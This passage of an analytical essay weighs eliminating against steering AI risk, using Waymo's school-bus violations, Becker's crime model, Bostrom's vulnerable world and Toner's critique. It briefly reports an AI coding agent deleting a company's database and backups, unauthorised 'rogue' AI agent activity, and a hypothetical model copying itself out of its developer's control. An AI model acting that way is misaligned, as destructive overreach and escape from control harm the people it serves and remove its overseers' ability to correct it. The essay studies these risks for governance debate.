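# Eliminating Risk or Steering Development: What AI Governance Should Aim For

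## The two aims and the terms of the dispute

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, company policies and public institutions through which societies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. People who want advanced AI governed disagree about what governance should achieve. Some favor the elimination aim, which is to prevent a class of harm before any instance occurs. Others favor the steering aim, which is to guide a system that is still developing, accept that some failures will occur, and make sure that people find and correct them. Regulators of drugs and chemicals have had the same dispute for decades, and much of its vocabulary comes from *Searching for Safety*, a 1988 book by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

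### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless taxi came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. The taxi belonged to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, which in Texas means drivers must stop and stay stopped. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the taxi was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus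 during the same stop, and there was no crash.

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped buses since September. The company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The software had long had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses. An August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and together with the older feature, this change sometimes caused it to class a waiting car as an obstruction and move it on. Waymo's monitoring caught the first known instance on 22 September, its engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had new software by 17 November.

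The Austin school district then reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had begun updating the cars. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The January failure seems to have had a different cause from the one the engineers had fixed, since this time a person gave the wrong answer.

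The district wanted to eliminate the risk. Before the failure, that would have required Waymo to show that its cars and their remote assistants would wait for school buses, and to keep the cars off the road at bus times until it had. After the failure, Waymo would have had to withdraw the cars until it could show this. Before the failure, steering would have required ways to notice trouble, such as cameras on the buses, monitoring inside the company, and a regulator to whom the district could complain. Afterwards, it would have required a diagnosis, a repair, and an independent check that the repair worked.

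Most of these mechanisms existed, but the check came late. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the November update was adequate only on 9 November 2026, after finding that most of the incidents had happened since the update. Waymo responds that it has received no citations since March. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have taken a middle course by putting safety drivers in the cars.

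### The case for each aim

The steering aim rests on the premise that nobody can list in advance all the harms a new technology will do, and that rules against the wrong harms take effort and leave the real danger unaddressed. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would die for lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers, which exploded. They argue that waiting until governments understand AI better is also a decision, and that it shapes what comes after. Instead of waiting, they want rules that legislators expect to revise, though they concede that institutions tend to keep the rules they have.

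Supporters of elimination start from harms that cannot be adequately remedied later. *Resilience* (Marchant and Stevens, 2017), a law review article that otherwise favours dealing with harm after the fact, gives the example of asbestos. The United States left asbestos mainly to lawsuits. Hundreds of thousands of workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, and damages could not make up for it. Banning asbestos in advance would have been far better. A ban in advance also places the burden of proof on the party that profits from the risk, and in Austin the people who bore the risk were children who had not agreed to it.

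Arguments about "zero risk" often confuse three questions: whether anyone can bring the risk to zero, whether doing so is worth what people give up, and whether the attempt itself does harm. In the bus case, taking the cars off the road at bus times would have brought Waymo's violations at those times to zero. Passengers would have given up a few hours of rides on school days. The halt would have left children worse off if Waymo's customers had switched to human drivers who pass buses more often.

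Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in encounters with school buses. The district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars among more than 7,000 in all, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, but these counts can't settle the claim without the number of buses each group met. A police official for the district said that about 98% of drivers cited once were not cited again. Comparing individual drivers with Waymo's whole fleet is unfair to the company, but it is relevant to whether Waymo's corrections were working.

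Prevention can remove most of a risk even if it cannot remove all of it. If each of 100 independent deployments has a 1% chance of serious failure, the chance that all 100 go well is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the chance of failure in each is cut to one in 10,000, that figure rises to 99%. The remaining 1% chance of at least one failure is residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. How far to reduce it depends on whether further safeguards would prevent enough harm to justify their cost, just as economists compare the cost of more policing with the crimes it would prevent.

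### Wildavsky on trial and error

Wildavsky argued that trying to prevent everything does harm, and explained how. He contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his description of anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", in which officials predict dangers and prevent them before damage is done. An example is a rule that keeps a drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe. Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and learn from it. One of his examples is a drug industry that can get a new treatment to patients quickly when a new disease appears. He thought that modern societies had put far too much into anticipation.

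Wildavsky opposed "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything without a prior guarantee that it will not go wrong. People learn which dangers are real largely by trying things and seeing some of them fail. A rule that forbids every trial not yet proved safe therefore prevents the trials that would have supplied the proof. Meanwhile, old hazards that the new thing might have reduced continue to do harm. Forecasters also get many dangers wrong, and a society that uses resources on imaginary dangers is less able to deal with real ones. For Wildavsky, safety "has a half-life" and decays unless people keep renewing it.

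Wildavsky found support in ecology and in earthquakes. The ecologist C. S. Holling had observed that populations in harsh, variable climates absorb shocks better than populations in stable ones. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one a year later killed far more in Managua, in a much poorer country. Wildavsky took this as evidence that wealth protects people better than prediction does. Both examples give his argument only limited support. In Holling's ecosystems the population survives, but many of its members die. And building codes, which are a form of anticipation, probably account for part of the low death toll in Los Angeles.

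The argument also depends on errors being survivable, because a society can learn from a failed trial only if it still exists afterwards and has institutions that notice what went wrong and pass the lesson on. Wildavsky took such institutions for granted, as Hidden Cove observes. With AI, even noticing errors can take a long time. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its AI agents, and was tracing that activity through a review that would take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*.

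### Recoverable and unrecoverable failure

A failure is recoverable if people and institutions can still respond and prevent it from happening again. It is unrecoverable if no correction is possible afterward, and the usual examples are human extinction and permanent loss of control over AI. A recoverable failure can still cause grave harm. If the car in Austin had killed a child, nothing could have undone the death, but the failure would count as recoverable because the district, the regulator and the company could all still have acted.

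It can be hard to tell at the time whether a failure is recoverable. In 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the latest backups, which were in the same storage volume, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. In its written explanation, the agent described such a deletion as the most "irreversible action possible". Two days after the incident, the founder confirmed that the company had its data back, according to Antena 3's *Dezastru în 9 secunde*. Whether a failure is recoverable depends partly on what people have prepared, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made this one much less serious.

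Wildavsky's reasoning does not hold when a failure is unrecoverable, because nobody can learn from it and try again. If each trial carries the same small chance *p* of such a failure, the chance of getting through *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Only learning could lower *p*, so supporters of steering have to hope that people can learn the same lessons from smaller failures and near misses. That is plausible if a catastrophe would resemble the earlier, smaller failures, but much less plausible if a capable system behaved well until it no longer had to.

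A large part of the dispute is therefore about facts, and two people with the same values can take opposite sides. Marchant and Stevens's scheme shows how much the choice between precaution and resilience depends on the forecast. They assigned the genetic modification of H5N1 influenza to precaution, because an escaped virus could do catastrophic and irreversible harm. They assigned AI to resilience. In 2017, the risks from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, seemed to them "diffuse and distant", and they thought that monitoring and "kill switches" could deal with harmful applications. A reader who believes that superintelligence is close, and that no switch would stop it, can accept their whole scheme but assign AI to precaution, which is roughly the case for a ban. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor,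 who want resilience at the centre of AI policy, would keep AI under resilience.

### Three recent arguments

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, rejects the elimination of risk as a goal because AI belongs to a system in which developers, firms, users and regulators all adjust to one another, and the behaviour of the whole does not follow from that of its parts. They adapt to a new rule as they would to any other disturbance. Paz imagines a regulator that classes AI for hiring and credit decisions as high-risk and requires bias audits. Firms respond by splitting each decision among several components, none of which crosses the legal threshold. The audits find no bias, but discrimination arises from how the components interact, and small firms that cannot afford the paperwork leave the market. Paz argues that governance should instead steer the system away from "harmful attractors",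 bad states into which it tends to settle, by mapping incentives, simulating policies before enacting them, and building in ways to revise them or roll them back.

The mechanism is believable and familiar from how firms respond to legal thresholds. But Paz asserts that the pattern recurs without documenting a real instance, and the only worked case is invented. It is therefore unclear how much harm moves elsewhere and how much disappears. That matters because a rule that displaces a tenth of a harm and ends the rest is a good rule. Firms can also learn to satisfy the outcome measures that Paz prefers. Irreversibility is a larger problem. Paz lists it among the defining properties of complex systems and concedes that by the time such harms become visible, correction may be impossible. Paz therefore asks for anticipatory design and cautious deployment in foundational infrastructure, which reintroduces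 anticipation without a test for where it should stop.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, objects to what regulators compare the system with, whereas Paz objects to how they picture it. In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticized a "nirvana approach" to policy, which measures reality against an ideal and calls every gap a failure. Zhang finds three of Demsetz's fallacies in proposals for AI. Some people assume, without checking, that human overseers or governments would do better than machines or companies. Others ignore the drawbacks of their own remedy. For example, Zhang reads Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI as a zero-risk standard, which no provider can meet and which pushes chatbots into refusing harmless requests. Still others compare a world with AI to a world without risk, as when they demand that software give explanations nobody could get from a human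 brain. Zhang would instead compare AI with the world as it is, where people are already biased, careless and opaque.

Waymo makes this kind of comparison on its own behalf. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that one of the company's cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked to under 6 miles an hour before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate for a human driver comes from Waymo's own model, but it is the right kind of figure to ask for.

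Zhang's advice works less well where there is nothing to compare. It assumes that people "can live well with these risks", and the risks Zhang names are familiar ones such as bias, misinformation and data leaks. There is no human record to serve as a baseline for a permanent loss of control over AI, and the two sides dispute whether people could live with that risk. Supporters of steering can also fall into nirvana thinking if they compare clumsy, real prohibition with ideal institutions that promptly notice and correct every error.

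Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that institutions of that kind do not yet exist for advanced AI. The leading developers publish policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and when they will hold a model back. These policies concentrate on prevention, which Mengesha agrees still comes first where human extinction is at stake. The expected loss is *p* × *h*, the chance of a failure times the harm it does. Prevention lowers *p* and response lowers *h*, so the next unit of effort should go to response if it would cut *h* by a larger proportion than the same effort spent on prevention would cut *p*. Mengesha thinks that it now would, because some failures will get past even 99% reliable prevention and because response has had so little investment. A firm that slows down or keeps standby capacity bears the cost, while everyone shares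 the benefit.

The remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. The registry is modelled on regimes such as the International Health Regulations, which require states to report outbreaks within fixed times.

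Mengesha argues that work on response offers the greater benefit but does not measure it. The small number of people working on a problem is weak evidence that more work would help, since others may have stayed away because little can be done. No response lowers *h* for an unrecoverable failure, so the next unit of effort should go to prevention unless a response can stop the failure at an earlier stage. Mengesha also accepts that rising severity and shorter response times make learning by doing "undesirable or infeasible" for advanced AI, which removes the process that Wildavsky's resilience depended on. Rehearsal has to replace it, but rehearsal relies on a library of scenarios, which are themselves predictions. Mengesha acknowledges that the library may omit the scenario that matters, and that organisations may file plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out.

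## Policing: how much crime to tolerate, and when one offence is too many

Nearly everyone would like there to be no burglary, and the law forbids all of it. But no country spends enough to prevent every burglary, and few people would accept the searches and curfews that this would require. Economists have a standard account of how much crime a society should tolerate, and when it should tolerate almost none.

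### Becker's model

The American economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asked "how many offenses should be permitted". Becker started from what crime costs. In the United States in 1965, crime and the fight against it cost about $21 billion, almost 4% of national income. More than $4 billion of that went on police, courts, prisons and probation, and firms and households spent about $2 billion more on guards, alarms and other protection. Becker proposed that society should choose its policing and its punishments to minimise the total loss, L:

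L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b p f O

Here O is the number of offences. D is the net harm they do, which is the harm to everyone else minus whatever the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with the number of offences and with p, the chance that an offence leads to punishment. f is the severity of the punishment, measured as the sum of money whose loss would hurt the offender equally. The last term is the cost of punishment to society, and b is the ratio of that cost to the offender's own loss. A fine costs society almost nothing because the money goes to somebody else, so b is close to zero. For prison, b is above one because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses.

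In Becker's model, people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. Raising either the probability of conviction (p) or the severity of punishment (f) therefore reduces the number of offences (O). A government that cared only about deterrence could push p close to 1, set f above anything an offender might gain, and cut crime almost as far as it liked. But it would have to pay for police, courts and prisons, and its spending would achieve less and less. Becker assumed that each additional offence does more harm than the one before, so the benefit of preventing one more shrinks as crime falls. The total loss from crime, enforcement and punishment is smallest when preventing one more offence would cost as much as the harm it would avert, and some crime normally remains at that point. The encyclopedia entry *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*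 (Fleury, 2019) therefore describes an "optimal amount of crime".

Raising the chance of punishment costs more than raising its severity, because catching and convicting people takes police and courts. If offenders were indifferent to risk, only the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity would matter to them. A government could then save money by repeatedly halving the chance and doubling the severity, until it caught almost nobody and ruined the few it caught. Becker thought this might explain the harsh and seldom applied penalties of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But American crime data suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, and juries may refuse to convict when a penalty seems excessive. Rare, severe penalties are also useless against an offence so destructive that no court would survive to impose them.

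Some readers object to counting a thief's gain as a benefit. Giving victims more weight lowers the optimal number of offences, but not usually to zero. It is more serious to leave out the harm that police do, such as wrongful arrests, which belongs in the formula but seldom appears in a police budget. Perfect enforcement, which detects and punishes every breach of a rule or physically prevents it, would also stop the lawbreaking that sometimes leads to better laws.

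### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town would have 100 offences a year without enforcement, and that each does harm of 10. Each unit of enforcement costs 50 and halves the number of offences. All punishments are fines, so the last term of Becker's formula is zero. With *e* units of enforcement, the total loss is 1,000 × 2⁻ᵉ + 50*e*.

| Units of enforcement | Offences | Harm | Cost of enforcement | Total loss |
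|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| 3.8 | 7.2 | 72 | 190 | 262 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 16 | 300 | 316 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 500 | 501 |

The fourth unit of enforcement prevents about six offences, which would have done harm of 62, so it is worth its price of 50. The fifth prevents only about three, and the harm avoided, 31, is less than the price. If the town can buy fractions of a unit, it should stop at about 3.8 and tolerate about seven offences a year. Buying ten units would reduce crime to one offence a decade, but the combined loss from crime and enforcement would be nearly twice as high.

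If each offence also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying value of one billion, the expected harm of an offence rises from 10 to about a million. The best amount of enforcement rises to about 20.4 units, and expected offences fall to about 0.00007 a year, which puts the yearly chance of the catastrophe at about one in 14 million. Harm per offence has risen 100,000-fold, but spending on enforcement has risen only about fivefold, from 190 to 1,020, because each unit halves the remaining offences. The expected harm from the offences that remain is still about 72. By the same rule, the town should tolerate about seven ordinary offences a year but almost none that could cause a catastrophe.

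In practice, nobody would know that the chance was 1 in 1,000, and underestimating it would be much worse than overestimating it. If the true chance were one in a million, a town that had prepared for 1 in 1,000 would waste about 425. If the town prepared for one in a million and the true chance were 1 in 1,000, its expected loss would be about 71,000 higher than necessary. This is the usual argument for precaution where a failure would be unrecoverable, and it is a good one provided that enforcement does no harm beyond what it costs.

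The example also assumes that the twentieth unit of enforcement works as well as the first. If one offender a year will act whatever the police do, deterrence cannot reduce offences below one a year. The expected loss then stays at a million a year or more, and the chance of the catastrophe over a century is about 10%.

### Zero tolerance and the alternatives

Zero-tolerance policing is the closest ordinary police work comes to the aim of elimination. Officers arrest, fine or stop people for minor disorder, such as public drinking or fare dodging, in the hope of preventing serious crime. The idea grew out of the "broken windows" theory, published in 1982 by the political scientist James Q. Wilson and the criminologist George Kelling. They argued that litter, vandalism and loitering frighten residents into moving away or staying indoors, and that more serious offenders take advantage when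 residents no longer keep informal order on the street. Wilson and Kelling never used the phrase "zero tolerance" and later objected that their theory didn't require large numbers of arrests.

New York made the approach famous. Between 1993 and 2013, the city's rate of arrests for minor offences rose by 55%, and its rate of violent crime fell by about 72%. But in the same period the police made many other changes, the economy improved, and more offenders went to prison. Some researchers who tried to isolate the effect of the arrests found a large effect, while others found a small one or none.

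Comparisons between areas are more informative. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) collects 56 studies containing 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder. Each test compared the change in crime in places that got the programme with the change in places that did not. The paper separates zero-tolerance programmes, which it calls aggressive order maintenance, from programmes in which police work with residents, landlords and city agencies to change whatever makes a place disorderly. Fifty-four of the tests gave figures that could be pooled.

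| Type of programme | Tests | Reduction in crime as reported | Reduction as a share of expected crime | 95% confidence interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54 | 26% | 21% | 11% to 29% less crime |
| Community problem-solving | 35 | 33% | 25% | 13% to 35% less crime |
| Zero tolerance | 19 | No significant effect | 9% | 8% more to 23% less crime |

The two columns of reductions differ because Braga and colleagues calculated their percentages from a ratio with later crime in the treated areas as part of the denominator. They report a ratio of 1.26 as a 26% reduction, but it means that treated areas had about 21% less crime than they would have had if crime there had changed as it did in the comparison areas.

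Zero tolerance may still reduce crime, as its confidence interval includes a fall of almost a quarter. The difference between the two approaches also partly reflects where they were tested. Most of the problem-solving tests took place at "hot spots", small clusters of addresses or street segments where crime concentrates, while most of the zero-tolerance tests covered whole neighbourhoods or police districts. In the larger areas alone, problem-solving cut crime by about 15% and zero tolerance by about 9%, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Only four tests tried zero tolerance at hot spots, too few to support a firm conclusion. Researchers assigned places at random in only 12 of the 59 tests, and results varied widely between programmes.

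Still, zero tolerance comes out worse in the comparison once its side effects are counted. New York's police made more than 680,000 pedestrian stops in 2011, with racial disparities that were excessive according to several analyses. Other research linked the city's stops and arrests to police misconduct, worse school results among minority children and psychological trauma. A policy with these side effects needs a clear benefit to justify it, and 19 tests have not established one.

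Problem-solving can be mundane. In a San Diego experiment, managers of troubled apartment complexes had to deal with disorder on their property, and crime there fell by 60%. In Philadelphia, researchers randomly chose vacant lots to be cleared and mowed, without involving the police, and shootings fell by 9%. These programmes fit the steering aim because someone has to find out why crime keeps happening at a particular place and change the cause. They are also prevention, since cleaning up a lot stops future shootings. So the evidence favours addressing diagnosed causes over punishing every breach as a way to prevent crime.

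The tests also bear on the fear, which Paz raised about AI rules, that control merely moves harm elsewhere. Thirty of them looked at neighbouring areas. Fourteen found that crime fell there too, ten found no change, three found a mixture, and three found that crime had simply moved. AI companies have lawyers and may respond differently from burglars and drug dealers, but displacement evidently needs to be measured case by case.

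Focused deterrence targets people instead of places. Police, social workers and community figures approach the small number of people behind most of a city's shootings, warn them that further violence will bring a swift response, and offer help to those who want to stop. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) covered 24 evaluations, none of them randomised. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) covers 50, nine of them randomised. Crime fell by 23% relative to comparison groups across all 50, and by 16% in the randomised trials, which give the more reliable estimate. The largest reductions came in programmes against gun violence by gangs and similar groups. Cities have struggled to run the programmes as designed and to sustain them, and researchers still don't know which parts of them reduce crime.

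All these programmes are selective, and none comes close to eliminating crime. The best pooled result in the disorder review, for problem-solving at hot spots, is a reduction of about 31% beyond what ordinary policing achieves. Two successive reductions of that size would amount to roughly one halving, while the town that faced a catastrophe needed twenty halvings.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

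In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would follow if that town were the whole world. Murders still happen in every country that tries to prevent them, and countries survive, but they might not if murderers had much more destructive tools. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

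Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but the physicists of 1933 could not have known that. If bombs had been easy to make, a small fraction of people would have set one off out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or to extort others. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual".

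The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably stop states from harming one another, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means the death of 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or anything at least as bad as either.

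Easy nuclear weapons illustrate one type of vulnerability, in which too many people can cause mass destruction. In another type, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something terrible. If technology had let either superpower destroy the other's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, each would have had reason to strike first for fear that the other would. Bostrom includes a race to build superintelligence in this type when a leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. In a third type, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.

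The remaining type is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. American scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. A similar error in that calculation could have ended life on Earth.

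Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. Halting technology altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though restricting particular lines of research may be wise. Changing people's motives would achieve little where mass destruction is easy, since halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance.

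Becker's tools fail here because deterrence works on people who weigh what they stand to lose, and the apocalyptic residual would act even if they were certain to be caught. The state would have to stop them before they acted, which would require surveillance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom supposes the price might fall to about $140 per person per year, so monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

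That price leaves out what happens when the software is wrong. If it raised a false alarm about one person in a thousand each day, officers would have to deal with about eight million. Real plotters would be extremely rare among the people flagged, and officers would be under strong pressure to act on weak evidence. Bostrom expects that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

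Domestic policing would not be enough either. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, so somebody would have to force it to. Domestic surveillance also does nothing to restrain states that are themselves the danger, and it may make them more formidable in war. Bostrom therefore wants a global authority that can settle the gravest disputes, which raises the problem of enforcing a treaty against a country that would gain by breaking it. The Cold War gives little reason for optimism, since both superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear war but lived with it for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

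Bostrom also argues that waiting for clear evidence before building a surveillance system could be fatal, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might allow only days or hours to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

### The risk of abuse

A future government could switch on a surveillance system that had been kept on standby. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is a real drawback. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live, and the trial and error that Wildavsky defends would then be impossible. Permanent tyranny of this kind is also an unrecoverable failure, so Bostrom's remedy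 adds to the risk of one such failure while it is meant to reduce the risk of another.

The town's invented figures can be used to compare the risk of catastrophe with the risk of tyranny. Suppose ordinary policing can supply at most ten units of enforcement, and anything more requires universal surveillance. With ten units, the expected loss from the catastrophe is about 98,000 a year. Surveillance would reduce the total loss to about 1,100. But if it brought even a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, it would add an expected loss of 100,000 and leave the town slightly worse off. Nobody can estimate either probability to within a factor of ten, so this calculation can't settle whether surveillance would be better.

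Technical safeguards might lower the risk of abuse. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent bodies consent, and that shows each official only what they need to see. This would protect people against one corrupt agency, but less well against a government that had captured all the bodies at once, as tyrannies usually do. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but a government could use the same argument to justify almost any emergency power in advance.

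Bostrom's conclusions are weaker than the Panopticon suggests. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The paper offers one reason for surveillance and global governance, whose strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is, and leaves open whether they would be desirable all things considered. That reason supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. It doesn't support watching people for tax evasion or dissent, though a surveillance system built for the first purpose could easily be used for the others.

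### Toner's objection

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects to the outlook behind such proposals. She borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel favoured "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition in which nobody decides the outcome, over "stasis", a world that planners engineer for stability and control. Toner finds stasis in much thinking about AI safety, and worldwide real-time surveillance is her clearest example. She also finds it in the preference for only a few leading AI projects, in nonproliferation (keeping a dangerous capability in few hands by restricting who may build, hold or use it), and in the 2023 push to make developers get a licence before training the most advanced models.

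When people ask Toner what the alternative is if black balls exist, she answers that humanity is then probably doomed anyway. Her stronger point is that a society that builds the Panopticon loses freedom even if the urn never held a black ball. She also thinks that many dangerous technologies are dark grey, meaning that the harm they do depends on the society that receives them. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, makes a similar observation about what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage. A pathogen may devastate one population and barely affect another that has immunity. Vaccines, better-defended computers and similar protections could turn some black balls grey without surveillance.

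This is a good reason to try defences first, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's case. "Probably doomed" leaves some chance of survival, and measures that raised that chance could be worth a great deal. Nielsen, who is far from favouring central control, thinks some recipes might be so hard to defend against that the only protection would be to stop people developing the technology. One example is a recipe for an easily made self-replicating machine that consumes everything around it.

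Toner concedes that catastrophic misuse of AI, or an AI system that catastrophically pursues its own goals, could be "game over for dynamism". An open society needs living people who can make choices, so a busy machine economy in which humans were dead or powerless would not qualify. She wants to prevent those outcomes, but thinks that doing so by massively concentrating power would also be a failure. She admits that she has no full solution and suggests transparency, whistleblower protection, independent audits, and openly available models, with some precautions before the most advanced ones are released. These measures help people notice and correct errors, but none would stop a determined person who already had the means to cause a catastrophe.

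### Restricting the means

Bostrom and Toner do agree on speeding up protective technologies, and Bostrom would also slow down dangerous ones. He lists some controls that are much narrower than the Panopticon. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody would need a synthesis machine at home. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms could run background checks on staff, and suppliers could check who their customers are. These measures are meant to eliminate one kind of catastrophe, while ordinary crime would still be left to the police.

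In the invented town, restricting the means is far more effective than more policing. If a control on an essential ingredient cut the chance of an offence turning catastrophic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, it would do as much as ten more units of enforcement. Nobody would have to wear a camera, and with the ten units that ordinary policing could supply, the total loss would fall from about 98,000 to about 600, plus the cost of the control.

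The approach requires an ingredient that can be controlled, so it works for enriched uranium but would fail for glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom warns that narrow controls protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time, so he still sees a case for the general capacity. Von Neumann, the mathematician whom Nielsen quotes on surviving technology, thought in 1955 that there was no general cure, and that the only safety possible was relative and lay in "day-to-day judgement".

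With AI, restrictions would apply to developers and those who can obtain their most capable systems, a much smaller group than everyone who might own a battery. Regulators can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. But each company has more power when there are fewer of them, and a restriction that kept dangerous AI away from criminals could leave it with people who used it to rule everyone else. Such a restriction could make those who keep the capability more likely to cause a catastrophe or seize permanent control. It reduces the overall danger only if this added risk is smaller than the reduction in the risk of catastrophe from the people it excludes.

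## Lawbreaking and civil disobedience as sources of legal change

Becker's optimum leaves some crime in place because preventing that crime would cost more than it saved. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim opposed eliminating crime for a different reason. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he argued that crime is a normal part of every healthy society and sometimes benefits it.

Durkheim thought crime could never disappear. He defined a crime as an act that offends strong feelings most people share. In his imagined community of saints, nobody steals or kills, but the saints are scandalized by faults that outsiders would overlook and punish them as crimes. Real societies have changed in a similar way. As respect for the individual grew, violence became rarer, and legislators began to punish slander and fraud, which earlier codes had let pass. A state therefore can't eliminate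 crime as a category, but it might come close to eliminating a particular crime. Ending murder would be a great gain even if society then began to punish insults.

Durkheim also thought that some crimes prepare the way for better laws, and he called such a crime "an anticipation of future morality". He writes that Athens justly condemned Socrates under its own law for his independence of mind, but that the city needed this independence because its old traditions no longer suited it. Heretics also broke the rules against free thought for centuries before governments repealed those rules.

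Durkheim denied that he was defending crime. He compared it to pain, which is useful to the body although nobody wants it, and he accepted that a society could have too much crime. But he was certain that some social disorder accompanied any marked fall in crime, which is hard to believe after New York's long fall in violent crime. His examples also rely on hindsight, since people remember Socrates because later generations took his side. Most thieves and murderers did not anticipate any change in morality, and Durkheim offers no way to tell at the time which offenders are ahead of their society.

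### Custers on perfect enforcement

Durkheim had no reason to think a state could stop every offence. In *The Right to Break the Law?*, the legal scholar Bart Custers (2023) thinks that technology is making this feasible and that the law would be worse as a result.

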